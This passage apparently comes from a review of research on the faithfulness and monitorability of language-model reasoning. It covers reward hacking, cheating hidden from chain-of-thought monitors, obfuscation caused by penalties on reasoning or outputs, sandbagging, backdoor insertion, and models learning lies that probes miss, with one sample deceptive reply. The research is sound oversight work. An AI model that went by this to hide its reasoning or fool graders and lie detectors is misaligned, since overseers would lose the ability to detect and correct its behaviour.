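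Tampering with the reasoning can also change how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step. When they altered the final sum, which the model only had to copy, it still wrote the original sum about half the time. That suggests the model did not fully rely on its written steps. But when they altered an intermediate sum inside the model's middle layers instead of in the text, the model mostly followed the change. They suggest that early layers detect an inconsistency in the text and later layers work around it. A model may therefore score poorly on a perturbation test because it caught the error, not because it ignores its reasoning when nobody tampers with it.

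### Training for one measure and testing on the others

Sun and colleagues built a framework called FaithMATE to test how training a model to score higher on one faithfulness measure affects the others. For each question, the model wrote 40 different chains of thought. The researchers scored each one on a single measure and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring chains as a preference pair.

They then trained in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring reasoning. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses the lowest-scoring reasoning. If P is the probability under the model in training and Q the probability under the original model, DPO minimises

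−log σ(β × [log(P(w)/Q(w)) − log(P(l)/Q(l))]),

where w is the preferred reasoning, l is the rejected reasoning, β is a constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The loss falls as the model makes the preferred reasoning more likely relative to the rejected one.

The models were Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The questions came from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science that supplies a relevant fact with each question, and LogiQA, a harder test of logical reasoning. Five of the six measures served as training targets, which gave 60 training runs. CC-SHAP took five minutes per evaluation, too slow to train on, so it was always held out. The parametric measure took even longer, at 20 minutes, while early answering took 0.04 seconds.

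Training raised the targeted score in 29 of 30 DPO runs and 26 of 30 fine-tuning runs. The table shows how the other scores changed. "Other contextual scores" are those from the four measures that alter the reasoning, excluding the training target.

| Training target | Other contextual scores that improved | Average change | Parametric scores that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
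| Early answering | 25 of 36 | +0.011 | 10 of 12 | +0.020 |
| Adding mistake | 21 of 36 | +0.011 | 9 of 12 | +0.015 |
| Filler token | 24 of 36 | +0.011 | 10 of 12 | +0.033 |
| Paraphrasing | 26 of 36 | +0.013 | 11 of 12 | +0.020 |
| Parametric | 36 of 48 | +0.008 | 12 of 12 | +0.040 |

Training for parametric faithfulness improved results on both parametric and contextual measures, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more reliable target. A plausible reason they give is that about 95% of the reasoning they selected for parametric faithfulness also counted as faithful on the contextual measures, while only 15–25% of the reasoning they selected by a contextual measure was also selected for parametric faithfulness.

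Parametric training's advantage is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary leaves out one parametric run, Llama fine-tuned on LogiQA, because its contextual scores all fell, but the table includes it. Without that run, parametric training improved 36 of 44 contextual scores by an average of 0.012. With the run included, parametric training still improved contextual scores slightly more often than the other targets did, but by less on average.

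Improving a model's score on one contextual measure often did not improve its score on another. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained with DPO for early answering on OpenBookQA, its early answering score tripled, from 0.026 to 0.081, but its adding mistake score fell by more than half, from 0.132 to 0.060. Training to improve the adding mistake score made paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 runs, including all six on OpenBookQA. A model can score well on adding mistake by reacting to every change in its reasoning, but to score well on paraphrasing it must ignore changes that don't affect the meaning.

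Combining models made this conflict clearer. One model added together the weight changes from two copies of Llama, one trained for early answering and the other for filler token. It scored 0.38 on both measures, up from 0.12 and 0.15 in the original Llama. Its adding-mistake score also rose, from 0.10 to 0.23, but its paraphrasing score moved further from zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. A model whose answers had simply become easier to disrupt would show the same pattern.

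There are still signs of a real improvement. CC-SHAP, the held-out measure, rose in 54 of the 60 runs, though mostly by a few hundredths. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO, but accuracy on LogiQA barely changed. There was no comparison model trained on randomly chosen reasoning, the kind of control Shi and colleagues added to the warmth experiment, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice on the same kind of question.

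Sun and colleagues read the cases where contextual scores had risen most and found that the reasoning usually fitted the answer better than before, but wasn't always more accurate. Asked which wheel would stop a car fastest, Qwen originally reasoned correctly that dry brake pads give the most friction, but then chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet brake pads, but explained that water increases friction by acting as a "bonding agent". Training had removed the contradiction by making the reasoning wrong too, and the early answering score for this question rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

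### Training models to say what influenced them

Other researchers train models to state in their reasoning what influenced the answer. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes verbalisation fine-tuning, a method intended to make models that learn to cheat during reinforcement learning at least say so.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and seven kinds of cue that pointed to wrong answers, such as the professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Whenever a cue changed the model's answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning to include the cue's influence. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the resulting examples, using only two of the seven kinds of cue. Next, they ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, the reward went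 to the wrong answer that the cue pointed to.

They compared this with reinforcement learning alone, and with first training the model to reason the same way whether or not a cue was present, much like the paired-prompt methods in the previous section. The main result is the share of all responses that are undetected hacks, which is

share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that admit it).

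The table shows the averages for the five cues that the first stage of training left out.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Admits the cue, before | Admits the cue, after | Follows the cue, after | Undetected hacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | about 99% | 88% |
| Ignore cues | 4% | 1% | about 99% | 99% |
| Admit cues | 43% | 94% | about 99% | 6% |

All three models learned to cheat almost every time, so verbalisation training changed only whether the model admitted it. The admissions are still valuable, because a developer who sees them can fix the reward and train again. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues had looked best, with 2.5% undetected hacks compared with 6% for the verbalising model. Reinforcement learning then undid that training, because following the cues increased the flawed reward. Admitting to following them did not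 reduce it, so the verbalising model was not trained out of doing so.

The verbalising model also admitted to following cues that had never been rewarded. In a second experiment, Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of reinforcement learning. The models still began to follow those cues about 70% of the time, and the verbalising model admitted it in 74% of cases. Undetected hacks made up 15% of its responses, compared with 63% after reinforcement learning alone.

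A model could get the same low rate of undetected hacks by admitting influence on every question. Turpin and colleagues checked for this with balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model admits real influence and how often it correctly says nothing when there was none. The verbalising model started at 68%, against a chance level of 50%, then rose to 77% during reinforcement learning before falling to 57% as it began to mention a cue nearly every time. By then it was following nearly every cue, so the admissions were mostly true, but they no longer helped identify which answers were affected. The admissions also became vaguer, often mentioning a hint without saying what the model would have answered otherwise.

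In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) penalize false admissions during training. A second model, the simulator, sees the original question along with the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. Reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it until it passes, for up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failures less likely. If a model claims that a cue influenced it when it didn't, the simulator wrongly expects the answer to change once the cue is removed, so training discourages the model from claiming influence every time.

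They measured the results with the geometric mean of two detection rates,

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared),

which is zero for a model that admits influence every time. Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights. In a direct comparison, their method gained 27 points and verbalisation fine-tuning gained 5.

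However, the improvement was narrow. On more varied changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training with cues that favoured an answer also didn't help with cues against one. Like verbalisation training, the method doesn't discourage the model from being influenced by cues. Hase and Potts note that a trained model may defer to the supposed Stanford professor as much as before.

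### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar idea, applied to a separate report rather than the chain of thought. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A second reward model scores this report, called a confession, for honesty alone. The confession's reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model can keep any reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

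OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. Like the rate of undetected hacks, this figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved.

The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly is usually easier than fooling the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests for a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of passing by tricking them, so cheating earns more reward. Suppose also that a false confession has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. To confess honestly, the model only has to point to the line of code that games the tests. If the judge accepts such evidence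 more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one. Honesty is then the easiest way to produce the signature, in the sense used in the first section.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge detected fewer and fewer of the failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The answers themselves did not improve, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

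It is less clear whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it and very rarely concealed anything deliberately. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to report plainly that it had failed an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. That could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly to avoid a consequence of doing well. The model often admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't explain why it had given them. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and see whether the training stops it.

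Confessions also cover only what developers think to ask about, while a chain of thought can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. Training for confessions changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in principle affect the answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by keeping the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model answers.

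### Doubt and self-checks

People often judge reasoning by whether it looks careful. They trust a model more if it writes "wait, let me reconsider" or goes back over a step. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether such phrases reflect real uncertainty. They compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models, with three estimates of which answer the model had settled on at each point:

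- A probe read the answer from the model's activations. Ordinary probes that looked at one word fragment at a time did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that combined activations from all the text so far.
- Forced answering interrupted the reasoning and made the model choose.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and reported whether the model had indicated an answer yet.

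On MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU knowledge test, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer long before the monitor did. The written reasoning still read as if the answer were undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three estimates started near chance and improved together, so the models seemed to be using the written reasoning to reach their answers.

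They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means the text kept pace with the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning looked performative even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond.

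In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the final answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. In another example, about Python, the model first favored an answer that was right for Python 2. The probe's prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

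To see how often expressed doubt was genuine, the researchers separated the responses in which the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux. The table shows how many times per 100 steps the model reconsidered, had a sudden realisation or backtracked.

| Marker | Confident throughout | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
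| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that these markers are genuine when they appear, and write in their abstract that the markers occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The table supports only the weaker claim that markers were a little over twice as common when the model was less confident. If the two groups of responses were equally long, about a quarter of the markers would come from responses in which the model stayed confident throughout.

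The timing is also inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux, written reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The patterns also changed a lot with the size of the window. A single "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model is changing its mind at that moment.

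Much of the written reasoning on easy questions made little difference to the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and cut the text by 68%. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy but cut the text by only 50%.

These results describe models whose developers mainly rewarded correct answers, not displays of doubt. Rewarding markers of doubt could weaken even the modest link that Boppana and colleagues found, as with the phrase "let me double-check" in the first section. It would be safer to reward correct answers to questions so hard that the model has to work through some of its reasoning in writing to solve them.

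## Rewarding or penalising what the reasoning says

Developers also check a model's reasoning for misbehaviour, often using a monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning and reports problems such as cheating. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model did. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A developer with a good monitor may be tempted to include its verdicts in the reward, so that the model loses points whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

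### Why innocent reasoning is informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that if training rewards only the final answer, the only pressure on the reasoning is to help reach a correct one. A model that plans to cheat gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its reasoning, and on a hard task it may need to write the plan down to follow it. Reasoning that contains no such plan is therefore some evidence that the model didn't cheat.

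Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and its reasoning mentions cheating on 80 of those and none of the others. It cheats on 20 of the 920 tasks where its reasoning doesn't mention cheating, or 2.2%. Now suppose a penalty on mentions of cheating reduces them from 80 to 5, but the model cheats as often as before. It now cheats on 95 of the 995 tasks where its reasoning doesn't mention cheating, or 9.5%. That is almost the overall rate of 10%, so the lack of a mention is no longer useful evidence that the model worked honestly. A monitor that flags mentions of cheating also raises 94% fewer alarms, which a developer could easily mistake for better behaviour.

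In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning can remove the statements while the misbehaviour continues. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced this result on open models. In other experiments, however, reasoning stayed readable under similar pressure.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

In March 2026, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah proposed a framework for predicting, before any training, which rewards will make reasoning harder to monitor. They split the reward into two parts:

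total reward = output reward + reasoning reward.

The output reward depends only on the final output, such as whether a program passes its tests. The reasoning reward, such as a monitor's penalty, depends only on the text of the chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the reasoning reward acts on the words the model writes, while the output reward acts on the computation behind them, because the model has to do whatever computation produces a good output.

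One of their test tasks was to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state. Suppose a coin starts heads up, and the instructions are to turn it over, leave it, turn it over and turn it over again. A model would naturally write "tails, tails, heads, tails" and answer "tails", and a monitor could follow every step. The output reward is for the correct final state. A reasoning reward can relate to it in three ways:

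- The rewards are in conflict if text that earns a high reasoning reward can't describe the computation needed for a high output reward. A penalty for mentioning heads or tails would be in conflict, because the model has to keep track of the coin to answer correctly.
- They are orthogonal if some text can earn a high reasoning reward and also describe that computation accurately. A reward for writing in capitals would be orthogonal, because the model can write "TAILS, TAILS, HEADS, TAILS".
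- They are aligned if earning a high reasoning reward forces the model to do computation that also improves the output. A reward for stating the coin's position correctly after each step would be aligned, because a model that does this also knows the final position.

Developers can create a conflict without meaning to censor the reasoning. One of the conflicting rewards in the coin task was a penalty on length, which developers might use just to save computing costs. After the model was trained with this penalty, its reasoning no longer made clear what it was keeping track of.

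Whether a penalty causes a conflict also depends on the task. Suppose a programming model passes its tests 30% of the time when it doesn't cheat. It receives a reward of 1 for passing and loses λ if its reasoning mentions cheating. The table shows its average reward in three situations.

| Situation | Honest work | Cheats and says so | Cheats without saying so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating is easy | 0.3 | 0.9 − λ | 0.9 |
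| Cheating is hard without a written plan | 0.3 | 0.9 − λ | 0.2 |
| The developer has fixed the tests | 0.3 | 0.1 − λ | 0.1 |

If cheating is easy, no penalty on the text can make honest work the best choice. If cheating requires a written plan, a penalty above 0.6 makes honest work the best choice, so training against the text could improve the behaviour. If the developer has fixed the tests, honest work is already the best choice and the penalty is unnecessary.

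Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on the coin task and on a task in which models inserted backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, into code. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. As the framework predicted, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones.

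Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to current models' strong tendency to reason openly, which training has to overcome. This may explain why some earlier experiments that penalised reasoning found no obfuscation. It also means a short experiment with no sign of harm is weak evidence about a much longer run.

The main limitation is that someone has to judge which category a pair of rewards belongs to. This is easy for the coin-flip task, because the required computation is obvious. It is much harder for a long programming task, or when the reasoning reward comes from a model whose scoring criteria nobody has written down. The category can also depend on a reward's strength. A length penalty leaves room to describe four coin flips if it starts at 1,000 words, but not if it starts at two.

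The framework also assumes that the reasoning is transparent before training starts, and covers only how training might make it less so. Boppana and colleagues found performative reasoning on easy questions, so that assumption doesn't always hold. A developer would need to check that the starting model's reasoning is transparent before relying on the framework's prediction.

### How training on outputs changes the reasoning

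Never rewarding or penalising the reasoning would be a simple way to avoid conflicts. After its 2025 experiments, OpenAI suggested that developers do this by training only against monitors of the output. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, found that a penalty on outputs can also change the reasoning.

The reason is visible in the formula that reinforcement learning uses to change the weights. Let z be the reasoning, o the output and P(o) a penalty on the output. The penalty changes the weights in proportion to the average of

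−P(o) × [∇ log π(z) + ∇ log π(o | z)],

where π(z) is the probability of the reasoning, π(o | z) is the probability of the output after that reasoning, and ∇ is the direction in which the weights must move to make the text more likely.

The term with π(z) changes the reasoning directly. Safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the reasoning along with the output. The term with π(o | z) targets only the output, but the same weights also produce the reasoning, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too.

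The researchers tested a remedy for each route. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the π(z) term, so only the reward for completing the task changes the reasoning directly. "Mind and face" uses separate models, with no shared weights, to write the reasoning and the output.

They tried both on three tasks, running each experiment ten times. In each task, they penalised outputs for mentioning something, then checked whether the reasoning still mentioned it.

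| Task | Reasoning after training with the output penalty | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle whose answer is stored in the script that checks it | Mentioned reading the script less often, though the answers were nearly always correct | Mentions fully restored, task reward still high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | No longer contained the expanded derivative | Expanded derivative mostly restored, reward unchanged |
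| Answer a question for which only a hint gives the "correct" answer | Mentioned the hint much less often, but the model still used it | Mentions about as frequent as without the penalty, but reward close to zero |

In the hint task, each remedy on its own also preserved the mentions but lowered the reward. The remedies improved monitorability without worsening task performance in only two of the three tasks, although the abstract describes them as a Pareto improvement.

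In the polynomial case, the model may have switched methods, because the prompt included worked examples of a method that doesn't need the expanded derivative. The researchers agree that this case shows a change in how the model reasoned, not obfuscation. It still matters to developers because a penalty on the output changed reasoning that the penalty wasn't meant to affect.

The team had reported spillover on a single task in an earlier note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025). Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the framework above, commented that the model probably needed little or no reasoning to cheat on that task. The team added more tasks in the later paper but still limits its claim to things the model didn't need to write down. It says the results are compatible with earlier evidence that models don't obfuscate reasoning they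 need to complete a task.

### Rewarding reasoning that reveals the output

Developers can also reward reasoning for being informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had a model write n responses to each question and gave response i the reward

(1/length of o(i)) × log[P(o(i) | z(i)) / average over k of P(o(i) | z(k))],

where z(i) and o(i) are its reasoning and output, and the average covers the reasoning from all n responses. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other responses.

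For example, suppose one of four outputs has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average over all four is 0.275, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four chains of thought are so vague that the output has a probability of 0.3 after any of them, the logarithm is 0.

On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the question is known. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) splits it into two parts:

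I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y),

where X is the question, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y any property of the output that a monitor might look for, such as whether a program cheats. The part with I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the monitor needs. The other part is information about everything else in the output, such as the names of variables, so training could raise the total without helping the monitor. The paper argues that no property gets harder to monitor if training only ever adds information to the reasoning. That is an assumption about training, so developers still need to test the result.

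The reward could also encourage the model to reason in a private code that predicts the output but that people can't read. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training can change which outputs follow a given chain of thought. They also cap the reward for the most informative responses to each question, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. They use no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

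They first tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to write shorter reasoning. That training had lowered the monitorability of its reasoning on the GPQA-Diamond science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as rated by a judge model. The new method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The gains carried over less well to other questions. The method recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 24% on AIME, a mathematics competition. They write in the abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the results on those two tests.

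A second experiment started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to cheat on programming tasks without saying so. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the informativeness reward, it detected 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training without the limit on changed meanings raised detection to 54.5%, but also raised false alarms to 20.1% of the other responses. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because a model rewarded for length wrote about as much and the monitor detected only 3.9% of its cheating.

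The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. But the reward avoids the main problem with penalising bad intentions. An openly stated plan to cheat predicts the output as well as an honest solution does, so the model doesn't lose reward by writing the plan down. Anwar and colleagues note that monitorability can improve either because the model describes the same behaviour more openly or because it switches to different behaviour with more informative reasoning. The reward doesn't favour either change, so a developer who wants less cheating has to train for that separately.

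### What the laboratories do

In 2025 work quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI advises developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of their most advanced models. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker described this as an "ongoing commitment" at OpenAI. Anthropic (2025) added a similar statement in December of that year to the system card (the published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5, saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

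Google DeepMind's safety research blog published a summary of the framework by Kaufmann and colleagues, who hope it can become the basis of an industry-wide approach. Their framework is more permissive than OpenAI's commitment because it implies that some rewards on the reasoning are harmless.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they broke their own rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether staff should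 avoid this.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains it is about 1 in 4,000. But if only 0.01% contain it, roughly the scale of the smaller error, 100 random checks have just a 1% chance of finding one. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

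The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes. OpenAI then built a system to detect them, scanned its past training runs and found that some graders had seen the reasoning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's report on the problem. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. When OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error, the monitorability score was the same.

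Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The evidence could still have missed an effect on something rare. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marked down only those. Those responses would make up 15 in every million training responses (the review says 150, an arithmetic error). Training might then remove the mentions without changing the average monitorability score. Redwood Research puts the chance that the errors taught OpenAI's models to leave out such signs at perhaps 3%.

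Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, even though OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had not been directly graded to any significant degree. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra wrote more, the gap from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, narrowed but remained on some tasks. Astra could also do many more tasks without any written reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal of the company's research, and the system card says OpenAI is now looking for ways to train for it without encouraging obfuscation.

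## Using a lie detector to label training data

A probe reads a model's activations, so it works even when the model writes little or no reasoning. Researchers have built probes that separate honest replies from deceptive ones very well on familiar kinds of text, so a low score from such a lie detector is another signature of good behaviour. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) made an early attempt to train with a probe in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They built a probe for sycophancy and lowered the reward for replies in which it detected sycophancy, which made several open models less sycophantic.

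In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested a less direct method than computing a reward from the probe. They used the probe only to choose which replies a careful reviewer should check, then trained models on the resulting labels.

### Cheap and expensive labellers

Most people who compare replies for a developer can't check every fact, so they may prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth. An expert who checked the facts would choose the truth, but experts are too expensive to read everything. Cundy and Gleave's method, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), sends experts the replies that seem likely to be deceptive. Experts first label a small set of replies as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits a probe to them. The probe then scores the other replies for deception.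 Experts judge those that score above a threshold, and cheap labellers judge the rest.

The method leaves an incentive to lie, because a lie that the detector misses still scores higher than the truth. Cundy and Gleave asked whether a model trained on these labels would become honest or learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

The researchers built a dataset called DolusChat, with about 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each example has background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one, an educational app with a faulty filter has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with the recommendations. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and adds that use of the app is up 12%.

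Cundy and Gleave fitted the detector, a simple probe on activations from the model's middle layer at the end of the reply, to 5% of the examples. Its AUROC was 0.993. Its catch rate, the share of lies it flagged, rose as they accepted more false alarms. It caught about 68% of lies while flagging 0.1% of truthful replies, and about 91% while flagging 1%. Catching more than 99% required flagging over 10% of truthful replies.

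Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, then either DPO or GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes eight replies to each question, and a reward model trained on the labellers' preferences scores them, which lets the model explore. DPO uses only the fixed pairs, so the model gets no feedback on new kinds of reply.

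### When lying pays

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a formula. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If R(truth) and R(lie) are the values of the two replies in a pair, the labeller chose the truthful one with probability

exp(R(truth)) / (exp(R(truth)) + exp(R(lie))).

The labeller therefore preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the lie was undetected and 12% of the time if it was detected. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match its formula.) A truthful reply was worth 1 even if the detector wrongly flagged it, because the expert would recognise it as true. An honest model therefore had nothing to gain from a lower detector score.

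If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie is worth

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t.

This is more than the truth's value of 1 only if t is below one third. The labels give a similar break-even point, since the labellers prefer the lie in more than half of pairs only if the catch rate is below about 38%. By this reasoning, even a mediocre detector that caught 60% of lies should make honesty the better choice.

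But a model that explores can learn to tell the kinds of lies that the detector usually misses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the lies in a group that makes up three quarters of all lies, and 10% of the rest. Its overall catch rate is 70%, so the average reward for a lie is −0.1. A lie from the smaller group earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 on average, well above the reward for telling the truth. If the model happens to tell a few of these lies during GRPO, their high rewards make them more common, until the model tells hardly any others. The catch rate measured before training then no longer applies. To remove the incentive completely, a detector would have to catch at least a third of every kind of lie that the model could learn to tell.

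### Detector accuracy and exploration

Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o judge whether the trained models' replies were deceptive. GPT-4o had no part in the labelling, and its judgements agreed with human ones 91% of the time. The table gives the deception rates under several conditions. The KL coefficient, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, was 0.1 by default.

| Training method | Detector's catch rate | KL coefficient | Replies that were lies |
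|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | Default | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | Default | 8% |
| GRPO | About 68% | Below 0.05 | About 90% |
| GRPO | About 68% | 0.5 | About 25% |
| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% |
| DPO | About 90% | Any value tested | Below 10% |

With GRPO, a fairly small change in the detector could turn a mostly honest model into a mostly deceptive one. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, GRPO models lied more than 85% of the time at catch rates of 60–70% and less than 25% of the time at catch rates above 80%. The turning point is uncertain because passages of the paper place it at different points between about 60% and 75%. That whole range is far above the one-third catch rate at which an average lie stops increasing expected reward, so the models were not telling average lies. The detector used in training missed nearly all the lies the GRPO models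 told.

A developer could still have caught many of these lies by lowering the threshold, though this would also have flagged more truthful replies. In the model that lied 93% of the time, many lies scored below the training threshold but well above typical truthful replies.

DPO gave very different results on the same labels. Its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates and never more than 65% at any catch rate, and the rate of lying changed gradually with the detector's accuracy. At a catch rate of 82%, a model that copied the labellers' choices would lie in 23% of its replies, but Cundy and Gleave observed 15%. The DPO models probably learned how often labellers preferred lies but not which lies they preferred, since a single pair of replies per question gives a model little chance to learn that.

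The original Llama model already lied in 22% of its replies on this dataset, often when the background facts described someone forcing the assistant to lie. A DPO model that lies just under 25% of the time is therefore no more honest than the original, and one that lies 15% of the time is only modestly better. The clearest success is the GRPO model trained with a 95% catch rate, which lied only 8% of the time. DPO also doesn't let the model explore during training, and methods that do usually produce better models overall.

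### Why the most accurate detectors worked

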